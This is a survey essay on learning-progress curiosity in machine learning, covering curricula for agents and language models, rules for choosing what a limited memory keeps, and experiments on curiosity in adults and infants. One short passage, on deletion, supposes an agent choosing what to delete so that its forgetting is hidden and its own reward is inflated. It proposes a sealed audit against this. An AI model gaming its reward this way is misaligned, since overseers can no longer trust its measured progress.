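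Across 57 Atari games, the bandit chose among 60 combinations of settings and reached a median of 113% of human performance. A fixed setting that researchers had already tuned for these games reached 118%, with a margin of error of six points. The bandit made this tuning unnecessary but did not improve on its result. On a small grid where Schaul and colleagues could calculate true learning progress, a bandit that used it came close to the best fixed behaviour, and one that used scores did less well.

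Returns can serve as a proxy for learning progress only because all the options are meant to raise the same score. If a robot were choosing between reaching and stacking, the highest returns would come from whichever task it had already mastered.

### Too many goals to track one by one

The methods so far keep a separate record for each option. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, an agent can try each goal only 20 times on average, and regularly testing itself on all of them would take far more attempts.

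Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, let a language model predict its own progress instead. They trained a small model, with 248 million parameters, to act in a text game called Little-Zoo, where it could pick up objects and grow plants and animals. A second trained copy of the same model read each goal and predicted the agent's chance of success, learning from recent successes and failures. The agent also kept earlier versions of this predictor:

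estimated absolute progress = |predicted success now − success predicted by the earlier version|

If the current predictor gives the goal of growing a lion a 30% chance of success and the earlier one gave it 10%, the estimated progress is 0.2. Because the predictor takes goals as text, an attempt at one goal also changes its predictions for related goals, including some the agent has never tried.

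About 80% of the 25,000 goals were impossible, often for reasons that were hard to spot. For example, no animal or plant can grow in a scene without water. Another 16% only required the agent to grasp something, and 0.1% involved growing carnivores. Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in every category. An agent that kept separate records for each goal never mastered growing carnivores.

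An agent whose goals had been sorted into groups by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN, because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could easily avoid. Even late in training, MAGELLAN explores by drawing a fifth of its goals uniformly at random, so about 16% of its attempts still go to impossible goals. On goals it had never seen, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 when using the expert groups and 0.53 when keeping a separate record for each goal, which starts every new goal at zero. Gaven and colleagues caution against generalising from such a small model and such a controlled game.

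### Choosing problems for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program marks them right or wrong. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

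Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, treated each difficulty level as an option in a bandit problem and used the average size of the advantages as the payoff. *DUMP* (2025) uses the same payoff, averaged over a sliding window, with a bandit that favours rarely tried options. Both treat it as an estimate of how much the model can learn. But suppose a fraction p of the answers is right. The right answers have an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and the wrong ones have an advantage of size p/√(p(1 − p)). Weighting each by how common it is gives:

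average size of advantage = 2√(p(1 − p))

The result is 1 when p is 50%, 0.6 when p is 10% or 90%, and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. Under right-or-wrong marking, the payoff therefore depends only on the current success rate, and the bandit favors problems that the model solves half the time. Two problems with the same success rate would get the same payoff, even if the model was improving quickly on one and stuck on the other.

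The method still helped a model with 3 billion parameters. On puzzles harder than those it had trained on, the model scored 54% on Countdown, an arithmetic game, compared with 48% when trained on random problems, and 35% on a logic puzzle, compared with 29%. With 7 billion parameters the results were mixed, and training on random problems worked slightly better for two of the three kinds of hard puzzle.

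*Actor-Curator* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring progress. After each update, it takes each answer the old model gave and divides the new model's probability of writing it by the old model's. It multiplies this ratio by the answer's score minus the expected score, then averages the results. Suppose half the answers were right, scoring 1, and the rest scored 0. If the update made each right answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 20% less likely, the average would be ½ × 1.2 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, which matches a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. If the update changed nothing, the average would be zero. Like prediction gain, this estimate uses the answers the model has just trained on, so it may overstate progress.

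A second network, the curator, learns from these estimates which problems to select, using an update closely related to EXP3. Because it takes the problems as input, it can score problems it has never selected. The table gives the best accuracy (%) that a 3-billion-parameter model reached within 100 training steps. The third column shows Chen and colleagues' method, and the fourth shows a method that predicts the success rate on each problem and selects problems with predicted rates near 50%.

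| Test | Uniform | Largest advantages | Near 50% success | Estimated improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Pattern puzzles | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The gain on the pattern puzzles is large. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the gain is two more correct answers, and uniform selection was best on the other mathematics test. When Gu and colleagues replaced the curator's payoff with the size of the advantages, the model did worse. The curator added about 9% to the training time.

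*Ladders of Thought* (2026) measures progress more directly. It sorts problems by how many reasoning steps they need, periodically tests the model on separate problems, and gives each difficulty level a reward based on how far accuracy exceeds a baseline. Using separate problems avoids scoring the model on its own training answers, but the extra tests take computation.

### Progress or middling success?

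Choosing tasks with a middling success rate is simpler than tracking progress, and the two rules often agree. If success on a task follows an S-shaped learning curve, it typically rises fastest at around 50%. The rules differ when tasks don't share the same curve, as in these four cases:

| Task | Success earlier | Success now | Middling success | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling coin tosses | 50% | 50% | First choice | Ignored |
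| A new skill that is improving fast | 5% | 20% | Low priority | High priority |
| An old skill that is slipping | 100% | 85% | Low priority | High priority |
| A skill that is still out of reach | 0% | 0% | Ignored | Ignored |

The middling rule has the advantage that a success rate is easier to measure than a change in one. With 50 attempts at a task whose success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. For the difference between two such measurements, it is 10 points, enough to hide a real gain of 5. If progress is measured as an absolute change, chance gains and losses also no longer cancel. An agent guessing coin tosses would then show about 8 points of progress on average, although its true progress is zero.

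*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) compares the rules on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploring, gathering materials and making tools. When every goal counted equally, choosing goals by absolute learning progress beat both choosing those with middling success rates and choosing uniformly, for two kinds of learner. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that problems of medium difficulty give language models informative training signals under GRPO, but aren't enough on their own to maximise final ability.

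### When the fastest progress is the wrong guide

Even with perfect measurements, the task with the most progress isn't always the best one to practise. Pappalardo and colleagues prove that choosing it is optimal if three conditions hold together:

- Every task matters equally.
- Practising one task doesn't immediately change performance on any other.
- Practising a task doesn't change how much the agent can learn later.

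The first condition is easy to relax by multiplying progress on each task by the task's importance. The other two rarely hold for a neural network that uses the same weights for every task, and a curriculum is useful largely because they don't hold. Grasping may be worth practising because it helps with stacking, even when progress at grasping is slow. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) similarly objects that standard bandits for language models treat problems as independent. It organises related problems into trees so that results on one can inform choices about others.

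This weakness is clearest when only one difficult goal matters. Until the agent first succeeds, its progress on that goal is zero, which gives it no reason to prefer one preparatory task to another. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore used a language model to predict, before training began, which Craftax goals would help with which others. They then multiplied the agent's measured progress on each goal by the sum of the goal's own importance and its expected benefit to other unsolved goals. They also used the language model to identify which skills would show that the agent was ready to practice a goal, and gave a tenth of the adaptive choices to goals for which it seemed ready.

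They tested four target goals, with five runs each. After about 1.5 billion steps, the success rates on three of them were:

| Target | Absolute progress alone | With the language model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at about the same level, but the advice made learning faster. Agents that practised only the target had a success rate of zero on all four. In the best run on the wood target, the advised agent first practised collecting smaller amounts, then moved to the full 64 as it became reliable at those. Agents without the advice about which goals help others never collected 64 pieces or placed a furnace by the end of training. The comparison puts the unadvised agent at a disadvantage, because that agent got no credit for progress on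 anything except the target.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the agent was usually making progress on at least one of them, and the advice mattered less. It sped up early learning for an agent that could use only basic actions, but made little difference by the end. For an agent that could also use skills it had learned for other goals, the advice raised the final success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%.

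## Which observations should a limited memory keep?

A robot whose skill at stacking is slipping can go back and practise. A world model that is forgetting a melody can relearn it only if the agent can hear the melody again or has kept a recording. Schmidhuber's advice was to keep every recording, and *Driven by Compression Progress* supports this with a calculation. A human life rarely lasts much longer than 3 × 10^9 seconds. Suppose the brain has 10^10 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, every synapse can hold 6 bits, and half of this capacity is free for raw data. The brain could then record for a whole lifetime at a rate of:

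½ × 10^10 × 10^4 × 6 bits / (3 × 10^9 seconds) = 10^5 bits per second

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates that the brain's synapses can store about 2.8 × 10^15 bits, which would raise the rate to about 470,000 bits per second. Neither figure shows that the brain keeps such a record. Both rates are much lower than raw video requires. The colour camera in the first section produces 720 million bits per second, so the 37.5 terabytes in Schmidhuber's calculation would hold less than five days of its output.

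Schmidhuber advises an agent to keep all its data if it can store them, because they are its only basis for what it knows about the world. A better compressor may later find structure in data that look random now, as with the digits of π.

Steunebrink and colleagues objected in 2013 that sensor data may outgrow storage, and particle physics already has this problem. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), experiments at the Large Hadron Collider can produce about a petabyte of raw data per second, which filters and compression reduce to about 50 terabytes. Unfiltered, the data would fill all the world's digital storage in about six months, based on the report's 2025 estimate of 16 zettabytes.

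Steunebrink and colleagues add that full storage is unnecessary, because the real world has regularities and an agent can compress what it observes. But the compression in Schmidhuber's 2008 theory is lossless, and lossless compression shrinks only the regular part of the data. An agent that recorded the clock, the static and the melody this way would end up storing mostly static. To save more space, it has to discard details permanently, and it may not yet know which details are noise.

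### How deletion distorts the measure

An agent has to test its old and new models on the same data, so anything it deletes drops out of the test. Suppose it has recordings from a kitchen and a garden, and its old model encodes each set in 100 bits. After more training in the kitchen, the new model encodes the kitchen recordings in 60 bits, but it has forgotten much about the garden and needs 150 bits for those recordings. The total rises from 200 bits to 210, so progress is −10. If the agent had already deleted the garden recordings, it would measure progress of +40.

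Deletion can therefore hide forgetting, and an agent that chooses what to delete can influence its own reward. One remedy is a sealed audit, a fixed set of test data that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect.

A random sample of the past is better for measurement, because its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole history, but the sample has to be large enough. If the change in loss varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average change has a standard error of 0.1 bits over 100 recordings and 0.01 bits over 10,000. A memory that holds only the most surprising recordings doesn't give an unbiased estimate, however large it is. An agent could keep a small random sample for measurement and fill the rest of its memory with recordings chosen for training.

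### Work, play and dream

Steunebrink and colleagues hold that a machine should learn to use less energy, input and time, and they count memory space as a form of energy. They call a machine efficient if it is reducing its use of energy and effective if it is reducing its use of time. In their account, learning is the compression of input, and curiosity is the drive to compress it. They insist on measuring time with an external clock, so that slower computations count as using more time.

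They propose three processes for managing this budget:

- **Work.** The machine pursues the goals its users give it. It may put interesting, unexpected events into a buffer for later, and it can learn from them if it has spare computing power, but it doesn't explore.
- **Play.** When it has no goals left or doesn't know how to reach them, it explores out of curiosity while a person watches over it.
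- **Dream.** When nobody can supervise it, it disconnects from the world and works through its buffers, adding what it learns to its knowledge. It also compresses what it knows, and with any time left over it invents tasks for the next day's play.

The three processes can run in parallel, but a machine will rarely have the resources for this. If it has too little computing power to process events as they happen and too little memory to store them indefinitely, it becomes "tired" when its buffers are full and has to dream before it can record anything else.

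This schedule sets when the machine processes its memories, but not which events it should store in the buffer. The machine can't choose those events directly by their learning progress, because it records an event during work and may not learn from it until it dreams.

AERA, the architecture in which Steunebrink and colleagues propose to use this schedule, chooses which models to keep instead of which observations. Each model is a small program of the form "A leads to B". With the model "pressing the switch leads to light", AERA predicts light when it detects someone pressing the switch, and it makes pressing the switch a subgoal when its goal is light. It builds new models when a prediction fails or something changes unexpectedly, tracks how reliable each one is, and deletes those that don't work in any context. It also compiles chains of useful, reliable models into faster code and moves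 the originals to disk. This saves time and working memory but uses more disk space, which is the least scarce of the three.

AERA had no mechanism for curiosity. Steunebrink and colleagues suggest that it could find and test models whose confidence values are changing quickly, which would be a simple way to follow learning progress. They had a working prototype of AERA and mention encouraging unpublished results, but they report no tests of the prototype, the proposed curiosity mechanism or the three-part schedule. They also acknowledge that searching for good candidates to test or compile would itself take time.

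### Four ways to score an observation

The simplest rule for a full memory ignores the content of the observations. In reservoir sampling, a memory with room for M items keeps the first M. After that, it admits the nth item with probability M/n and deletes a random stored item to make room. If M is 100, the thousandth item has a 10% chance of entering. Every earlier item then also has a 10% chance of still being there, so the memory is always a uniform random sample of the past.

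The second rule keeps whatever is most surprising. Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, define surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability that a model fitted to the memory gives to the new item's label. They then combine it with learnability, which is how well the model predicts the label once it has absorbed the item:

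surprise = −log p(label, given the memory)

learnability = log p(label, given the memory and the new item)

combined score = surprise + η × learnability

The constant η sets the weight on learnability. When η is 1, the combined score is the improvement in the model's log probability for the item, which Elmoznino and colleagues call learning progress.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model as a reference. They train it on separate "holdout" data and subtract its loss from that of the main model:

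reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of the holdout model

If the holdout model can predict the item without having seen it, other data must contain the regularity behind the item, and the main model should be able to learn that regularity too. If both models predict the item badly, it is probably noise.

Suppose an agent learning to name animals has many photographs of cats and dogs in memory. It receives photographs of another cat, a cat labelled "dog", and its first hedgehog. The table gives invented label probabilities and the resulting scores in bits, with η set to 1. Reservoir sampling would give all three photographs the same chance of being kept.

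| Item | Probability before | Probability after absorbing the item | Holdout model's probability | Surprise | Combined score | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat | 95% | 96% | 95% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| First hedgehog | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Surprise ranks the mislabelled cat first, but the combined score puts the hedgehog above it because the many cats in memory keep the model from learning the wrong label. Raising η to 2 would lower the mislabelled cat's score to −4 and leave the hedgehog's at 2.

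The combined score works less well when the memory contains nothing similar. If the first hedgehog had the label "teapot", no other hedgehog would contradict it, so the model could easily learn the mistake and the item would score well. Reducible loss would detect the mistake, provided the holdout data contained hedgehogs. Without them, the holdout model would also fail on a correctly labelled hedgehog, and that item would score zero. Mindermann and colleagues consider a zero score desirable for unusual items, since they choose the holdout data to resemble the test data, but they warn that the method could neglect minority groups for the same reason.

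Mindermann and colleagues use their score to choose which items to train on, but deleting items by the same rule would be risky. A familiar photograph of a cat scores zero because the model has nothing more to learn from it. If the model later forgets cats, their method selects the photograph on the next pass through the data. An agent that had deleted all its familiar cat photographs would have none left to select.

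### How the rules performed

For several years, choosing memories at random was hard to beat. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier comparisons of rules for filling a memory, one with reinforcement learning agents (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) and one with language models (Araujo and colleagues, 2022). Reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of past observations, did best in the first, and choosing by surprise did poorly in both.

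Sun and colleagues first built a greedy method that replaced the lowest-scoring item in memory whenever a sufficiently better one arrived. The method filled the memory with outliers unless the score included learnability, in which case it chose items spread across the data. A classifier trained only on a very small memory chosen this way did better than one trained on a random sample of the same size.

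When the agent learned one task after another, the greedy method replaced many old examples too early, as soon as a new task began, because everything about the task was surprising at first. The agent sees plenty of new examples during the new task anyway, and that is when it most needs the old ones to prevent forgetting. To confirm this, Sun and colleagues replaced random items in a 200-item memory at different points during each of five image-recognition tasks. The earlier they made the replacement, the worse the final accuracy.

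Their solution, InfoRS, applies reservoir sampling only to items whose combined score is above a threshold based on the average score so far. An item that passes still has only a chance of being stored, so the memory changes gradually. If one task starts to dominate the memory, further items from that task become less surprising and fewer of them pass. Sun and colleagues tested this by making one task up to 30 times as frequent as the others. InfoRS lost less accuracy than ordinary reservoir sampling as the imbalance grew. When the tasks were equally frequent, the two methods did about equally well.

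Mindermann and colleagues reported larger gains from reducible loss. At each step they drew a large random batch and trained on the highest-scoring tenth. On Clothing-1M, which contains over a million web images, many with wrong labels, this took 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, averaged over several kinds of network. For one network, they also measured computation, including that used to train the holdout model, and found it was 2.7 times lower. In another test, they randomly changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Final accuracy was 28% when they chose the images with the highest loss, 85% with random selection and 91% with reducible loss.

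These gains did not carry over to training a language model from scratch. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on the same graphics card. The table gives their average scores on GLUE, a set of language tests.

| Training time | Ordinary training | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.5 |
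| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.8 |

Selecting examples by reducible loss also failed to improve the model's loss on new text in any of three collections. Ordinary training did as well even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent scoring extra examples. They argue that many reported speed-ups come from unfair comparisons. A network normally takes smaller and smaller steps as training ends and performs best only after the last of them, so a method looks better than it is when its finished run is compared with another method's unfinished one. The type of data may also matter, since Mindermann and colleagues found the largest benefits where many labels were wrong.

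Researchers have kept using the score. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies it to the experiences an agent replays. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces computation by showing the holdout examples to the language model in its input instead of training a holdout model. In one test on questions from Yahoo Answers, this method won slightly under half of its comparisons with the original.

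In 2025, Hazard and colleagues returned to plain surprise as the way to choose what to store. Their language model learned a series of text-classification tasks while keeping 2% of the data for replay. Before training on each task, they measured the model's average surprise per word fragment on every text and stored the texts with the highest averages. Replaying these texts worked better than replaying random ones. They also kept a slow copy of the model's trainable weights, a moving average like the old model in γ-progress. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by up to five percentage points over the previous best on a long series of tasks.

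They attribute the earlier failures of replay partly to comparisons in which it had no information about where one task ended and the next began. Their method has this information and gives every task an equal share of the memory, so a surprising new task can't push out all the old ones. This removes much of the problem Sun and colleagues found with greedy selection.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. In it, the limit on forgetting depends on how closely the memory resembles past data, which would seem to favour a random sample. Hazard and colleagues reply that most texts are already easy for the model and contribute little to its training, so the surprising ones better represent what it still has to learn. This is plausible for fairly clean text, but if a robot chose camera images the same way, its memory could fill up with static.

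In reinforcement learning, old experiences also become less relevant as the agent's behaviour changes. The replay buffer in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* stores complete episodes and lowers their priority as they age. When the buffer is full, it deletes the episode with the lowest priority.

### Neural memories that write by surprise

An agent can also store the past in the weights of a network, without keeping separate recordings. In Titans (Behrouz et al., 2024), a language model contains a small memory network that keeps learning while the model reads. The memory network learns to associate keys with values that the model computes from the text. The gradient of its prediction error measures surprise, so a surprising passage changes the weights more than a predictable one. A momentum term carries the surprise over to the text that follows,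 and a forgetting term gradually shrinks the weights to make room for new information.

A simple example of how such a memory handles noise has a single weight m and no momentum or forgetting. Suppose the error is (m − v)², where v is the value to remember, and each update moves m a fifth of the way towards v. If v is always 1 and m starts at 0, the first three updates are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, so the memory changes less as it learns. If v is randomly 1 or −1, the average size of an update stays at 0.2, and later updates partly erase earlier ones. Momentum and forgetting would change these figures, but the memory still couldn't distinguish a new fact from noise by the size of the error alone. Yaad, a 2025 design by Behrouz and colleagues, limits the influence of very large errors, which protects the memory against occasional outliers but not against steady, moderate noise.

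### Agents that learn what to retain

An agent based on a language model may take dozens of steps when it uses apps for someone, and the record of those steps can outgrow the amount of text that the model can use well. In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) train a very small scoring program to choose which steps to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need next. For training, they label a step as important if it introduced an identifier, such as a login token, that at least three later steps used. The program keeps the highest-scoring steps word for word, up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), along with the latest five steps.

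They tested the method on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| What the agent kept | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.0 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 31.7 |
| Steps chosen by the scoring program | 41.1 | 73.7 | 37.5 | 14.3 |
| Most recent steps | 34.5 | 59.6 | 27.1 | 17.5 |
| Summary by a language model | 26.2 | 57.9 | 16.7 | 4.8 |

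In one task, the agent had to build a playlist from songs listed in a note. When it kept only recent steps, it lost the note and its login details, and kept fetching them again until it ran out of steps. A summary preserved the plan but not the exact details. The scoring program kept the note and the logins, and the agent finished. But the program's good overall result depends heavily on the easy tasks. On the hard ones, keeping everything worked more than twice as well as the program, and keeping only the latest steps worked slightly better.

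An agent with room to store everything may still be unable to find what it needs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MemCoRe*, examined an existing memory system that kept nearly all the information from long conversations. When the agent searched this memory for evidence to answer a question, the top 20 results left out nearly half of the relevant evidence, and 28% of the results were near-duplicates.

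Their own system uses a language model to compare each new observation with similar ones in memory. It merges redundant observations with existing entries, links related ones, and adds novel ones separately. With GPT-4o-mini, its average score on a test of conversational memory was 43.8, against 42.0 for the best alternative. With GPT-4o, the gap was only 0.3 points. The system keeps the original text when it merges entries, so it reduces clutter in the search results more than it reduces storage.

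### Keeping what changes decisions

Learning progress can miss observations that an agent needs to remember. A login token, for example, is random by design, so an agent that sees it once can't compress it or learn a general rule from it. Yet the agent may fail its task if it forgets a single character. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes that a memory should instead preserve the differences between histories that call for different actions.

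The framework comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much quality a compressed signal must lose at a given size. Here the size is K, the number of different memory states available when the agent acts, and the loss is the reduction in the value of its decisions. Suppose a robot has to reach the other side of a river, and remembers one of three things about the bridge:

| State of the bridge | Value of using the bridge | Value of a detour |
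|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Icy | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Collapsed | 0 | 0.7 |

The robot can safely merge "icy" and "collapsed" into one memory, because the detour is best in both cases. If it merges "dry" with "icy", its safest choice is still the detour, which costs it 0.3 when the bridge is dry. In general, the cost of merging a group of histories is:

cost = min over actions of [max over histories of (value of the best action − value of this action)]

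Histories can share a memory with a loss of at most ε exactly when a single action is within ε of the best for each of them. This condition is the framework's forgetting boundary. Checking the histories in pairs isn't enough. With three histories and three actions, each action might be within ε of the best for a different pair but not for the third history, so any two histories could share a memory but all three could not.

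Deciding whether K memory states are enough to achieve a given loss is NP-complete, so no fast general solution is known. The proposed system, DeMem, therefore starts with broad groups of histories and splits one only when there is good evidence that its members need different actions. The paper proves a limit on how much value DeMem loses over time, with separate terms for merging histories, learning the best actions, and exploring enough to detect conflicts.

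On LoCoMo, a test of question answering over very long conversations, DeMem scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.888 for the next best system and 0.681 for giving the model the entire conversation. The lead over the next best system is smaller than the reported variation between runs (about 0.04). DeMem also retrieved 83% of the relevant evidence, compared with 66% for searching by similarity of description. The practical system differs from the theory because each "action" is a written answer, and the system must estimate whether two answers conflict.

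DeMem limits the number of memory states the agent can use when it acts, not the amount of data it stores, so it doesn't settle the original disagreement about archives. The criterion also depends on knowing which decisions the agent will face. The robot can merge an icy bridge with a collapsed one when choosing a route, but if someone later asks it to inspect the bridge for damage, it will lack the information it needs. Data that improve a general world model may be more useful for decisions nobody has anticipated, which is Schmidhuber's reason for keeping them.

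### Which of these systems measure learning progress?

Most of them use something else:

| Method | What it uses to choose | Does it measure learning progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | Chance | No |
| Surprise-based replay and Titans | Size or gradient of the current error | No, surprise is a substitute |
| Surprise plus learnability | Change in a helper model's prediction of the new item | Yes, when η is 1, but only for the helper model |
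| Reducible loss | Gap between the current model and a holdout model | No, it estimates the progress still available |
| AERA | Reliability of its models | No, though its designers propose following changes in confidence |
| Lia and Mazumder's scoring program | Predicted later use | No |
| MemCoRe | A language model's judgement of redundancy | No |
| DeMem | Effect on decisions | No, it has a different aim |

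The helper model in Sun and colleagues' method is a simple linear model that works on features from the main network, so it is quick to update and test on each new item, whereas a full network would need training first. But an item may be much easier or harder for the main network to learn than for the helper. Hazard and colleagues' system already keeps a slow copy of the main model's weights, so it could measure that model's own progress just by comparing the errors of the slow and current copies on each stored text.

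The agent can make this comparison only after its model has trained on the item, so it would have to store new observations provisionally. Under the schedule of Steunebrink and colleagues, it could fill a buffer while it works, train on it while it dreams, and then decide what to delete. It would still need another rule for items that no longer produce any progress. It can safely delete static, but it has to keep familiar pictures of cats so that it doesn't forget what a cat looks like.

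## Do people and infants follow their own learning progress?

People also have more to study than they have time for, and psychologists have tested whether they choose as the IAC robots did. Suppose a woman has played two card games equally often and now wins 70% of her rounds at both. In one game she started at 50%, and in the other she has always won 70%. The games are equally familiar and difficult for her, so if she seeks novelty, difficulty or medium complexity, she has no reason to prefer either. If she follows learning progress, she will choose the game she has improved at.

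These motives are harder to separate in most real activities. As people practise something learnable, it becomes more familiar and easier, and their progress slows. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants aged seven and eight months. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very unpredictable, according to a statistical model of the sequence. This is consistent with a fixed preference for medium complexity, but also with infants following their learning progress, because they have little left to learn from very predictable events and may be unable to learn from very unpredictable ones.

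### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game. On each turn, a player chose one of four families of monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. Everyone practised 15 times with each family, then chose freely among the families for 250 turns.

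The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. The table shows how the two groups divided their free turns.

| What determined a monster's favourite food | Free choice | Preparing for a test |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 33% | 21% |
| One of two features that varied | 21% | 19% |
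| A combination of two features | 22% | 23% |
| Nothing, the answer was random | 23% | 37% |

Players preparing for a test spent more time on the random family than on any other, though a player who followed only learning progress would soon have left it. They may have kept searching for a rule because the researchers had asked them to learn about all four families. Even so, 88 of the 196 mastered all three learnable families, meaning they guessed right at least 13 times out of 15. In the free-choice group, 52 of 186 did so, though no one had asked them to learn.

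To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each player:

value of a family = a × success rate + b × progress

The success rate covers the player's last 15 guesses about that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the success rate in the first ten of these guesses and in the last nine, so four guesses count in both. The weights a and b vary from player to player, and the model predicts that a player is more likely to choose a family with a higher value. The random family helps to separate the two signals because players improve neither at it nor at a family they have mastered, but they do badly at the random family and well at the mastered one.

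The researchers compared this model with three others, which used success rate alone, progress alone, or neither. They scored each with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. Random choice scored 693 and the full model, with both signals, averaged 492, so the full model gave the players' actual choices a typical probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for random choice. The full model had the best score for nearly three quarters of the players. But its average lead over each player's next best model was only about 22 points, so a single signal could usually account for most of the improvement over random choice.

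The fitted weights give some indication of how much success rate and progress each affected choices, which these scores don't separate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on success rate was 0.26 in the free-choice group, which leaned towards easy families, and −0.23 in the group preparing for a test, which leaned towards hard ones. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. Individual weights on progress varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many players must have had negative weights and tended to avoid families where their performance was changing. The results are therefore better evidence that progress affects people's choices than that people generally seek it.

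The measure of progress is also noisy. Because it is an absolute difference calculated from so few guesses, a player who guessed at random would show about 14 percentage points of progress on average. Novelty is another possible confound. Ten and colleagues found that both signals still mattered when they added a measure of familiarity. However, they caution that familiarity in this game depends entirely on the player's past choices, so using it to explain those choices is circular.

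They also compared players who mainly followed progress with players who mainly sought low success rates. Of the progress followers, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. The progress followers were also less drawn to the random family. The theory predicts these results, but mastery could partly be the reason players were classed as progress followers. A player who discovers the rule for the hardest family suddenly improves at it, and if she then keeps practising it, the model will class her as a progress follower.

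### What makes infants look away

Researchers can't ask infants to guess, so they calculate how much an ideal learner would have learned from the events an infant saw. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind that Poli and others published in 2020. Eight-month-olds watched a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then reappear in one of four places. Each sequence repeated this up to 15 times, and the shape reappeared in one particular place 100%, 80% or 60% of the time, depending on the sequence. The sequence ended if the infant looked away for more than a second.

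The ideal learner begins by giving each place a probability of 25%. If the shape appears at the top left, that probability might rise to 40% and the others fall to 20%. The information gain, which here compares successive predictions as in Storck and colleagues' 1995 system, is 0.078 bits. Applying the same updating rule to later events shows how information gain can differ from surprise:

| Event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
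|---|---|---|
| First appearance, at the top left | 2.0 | 0.078 |
| Top left for the third time in a row | 1.0 | 0.015 |
| Somewhere else, after two at the top left | 2.6 | 0.063 |
| Somewhere else, after ten at the top left | 3.8 | 0.034 |

The exception after ten appearances is more surprising than the one after two, but it changes the learner's predictions only about half as much because the learner already has more evidence. The design also helps separate learning progress from medium complexity. In a 60% sequence, the next place stays moderately unpredictable however long the infant watches, but the information gain shrinks over time.

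Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than the other measures tested in 2020. The infants looked longer at more informative events and tended to look away once they had nothing new to learn from the sequence. Surprise and predictability also had some influence, but less.

De Boer and colleagues repeated the analysis on 60 infants, some of them from the original experiment, so this was not an independent replication. They controlled for trial number, which matters because information gain usually falls during a sequence as infants get tired. Information gain again predicted longer looking, and surprise did not. This time, infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable. They turned to the shape about 180 milliseconds faster when it appeared in its most common location, which suggests that they had learned where to expect it.

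The same children took an intelligence test at three and a half. The planned linear analysis found no link between their IQ and how closely their looking had followed information gain in infancy. A more flexible curve accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ, but the link was clear only among the 20 children whose looking had followed information gain most closely. With so few children, this finding needs an independent test.

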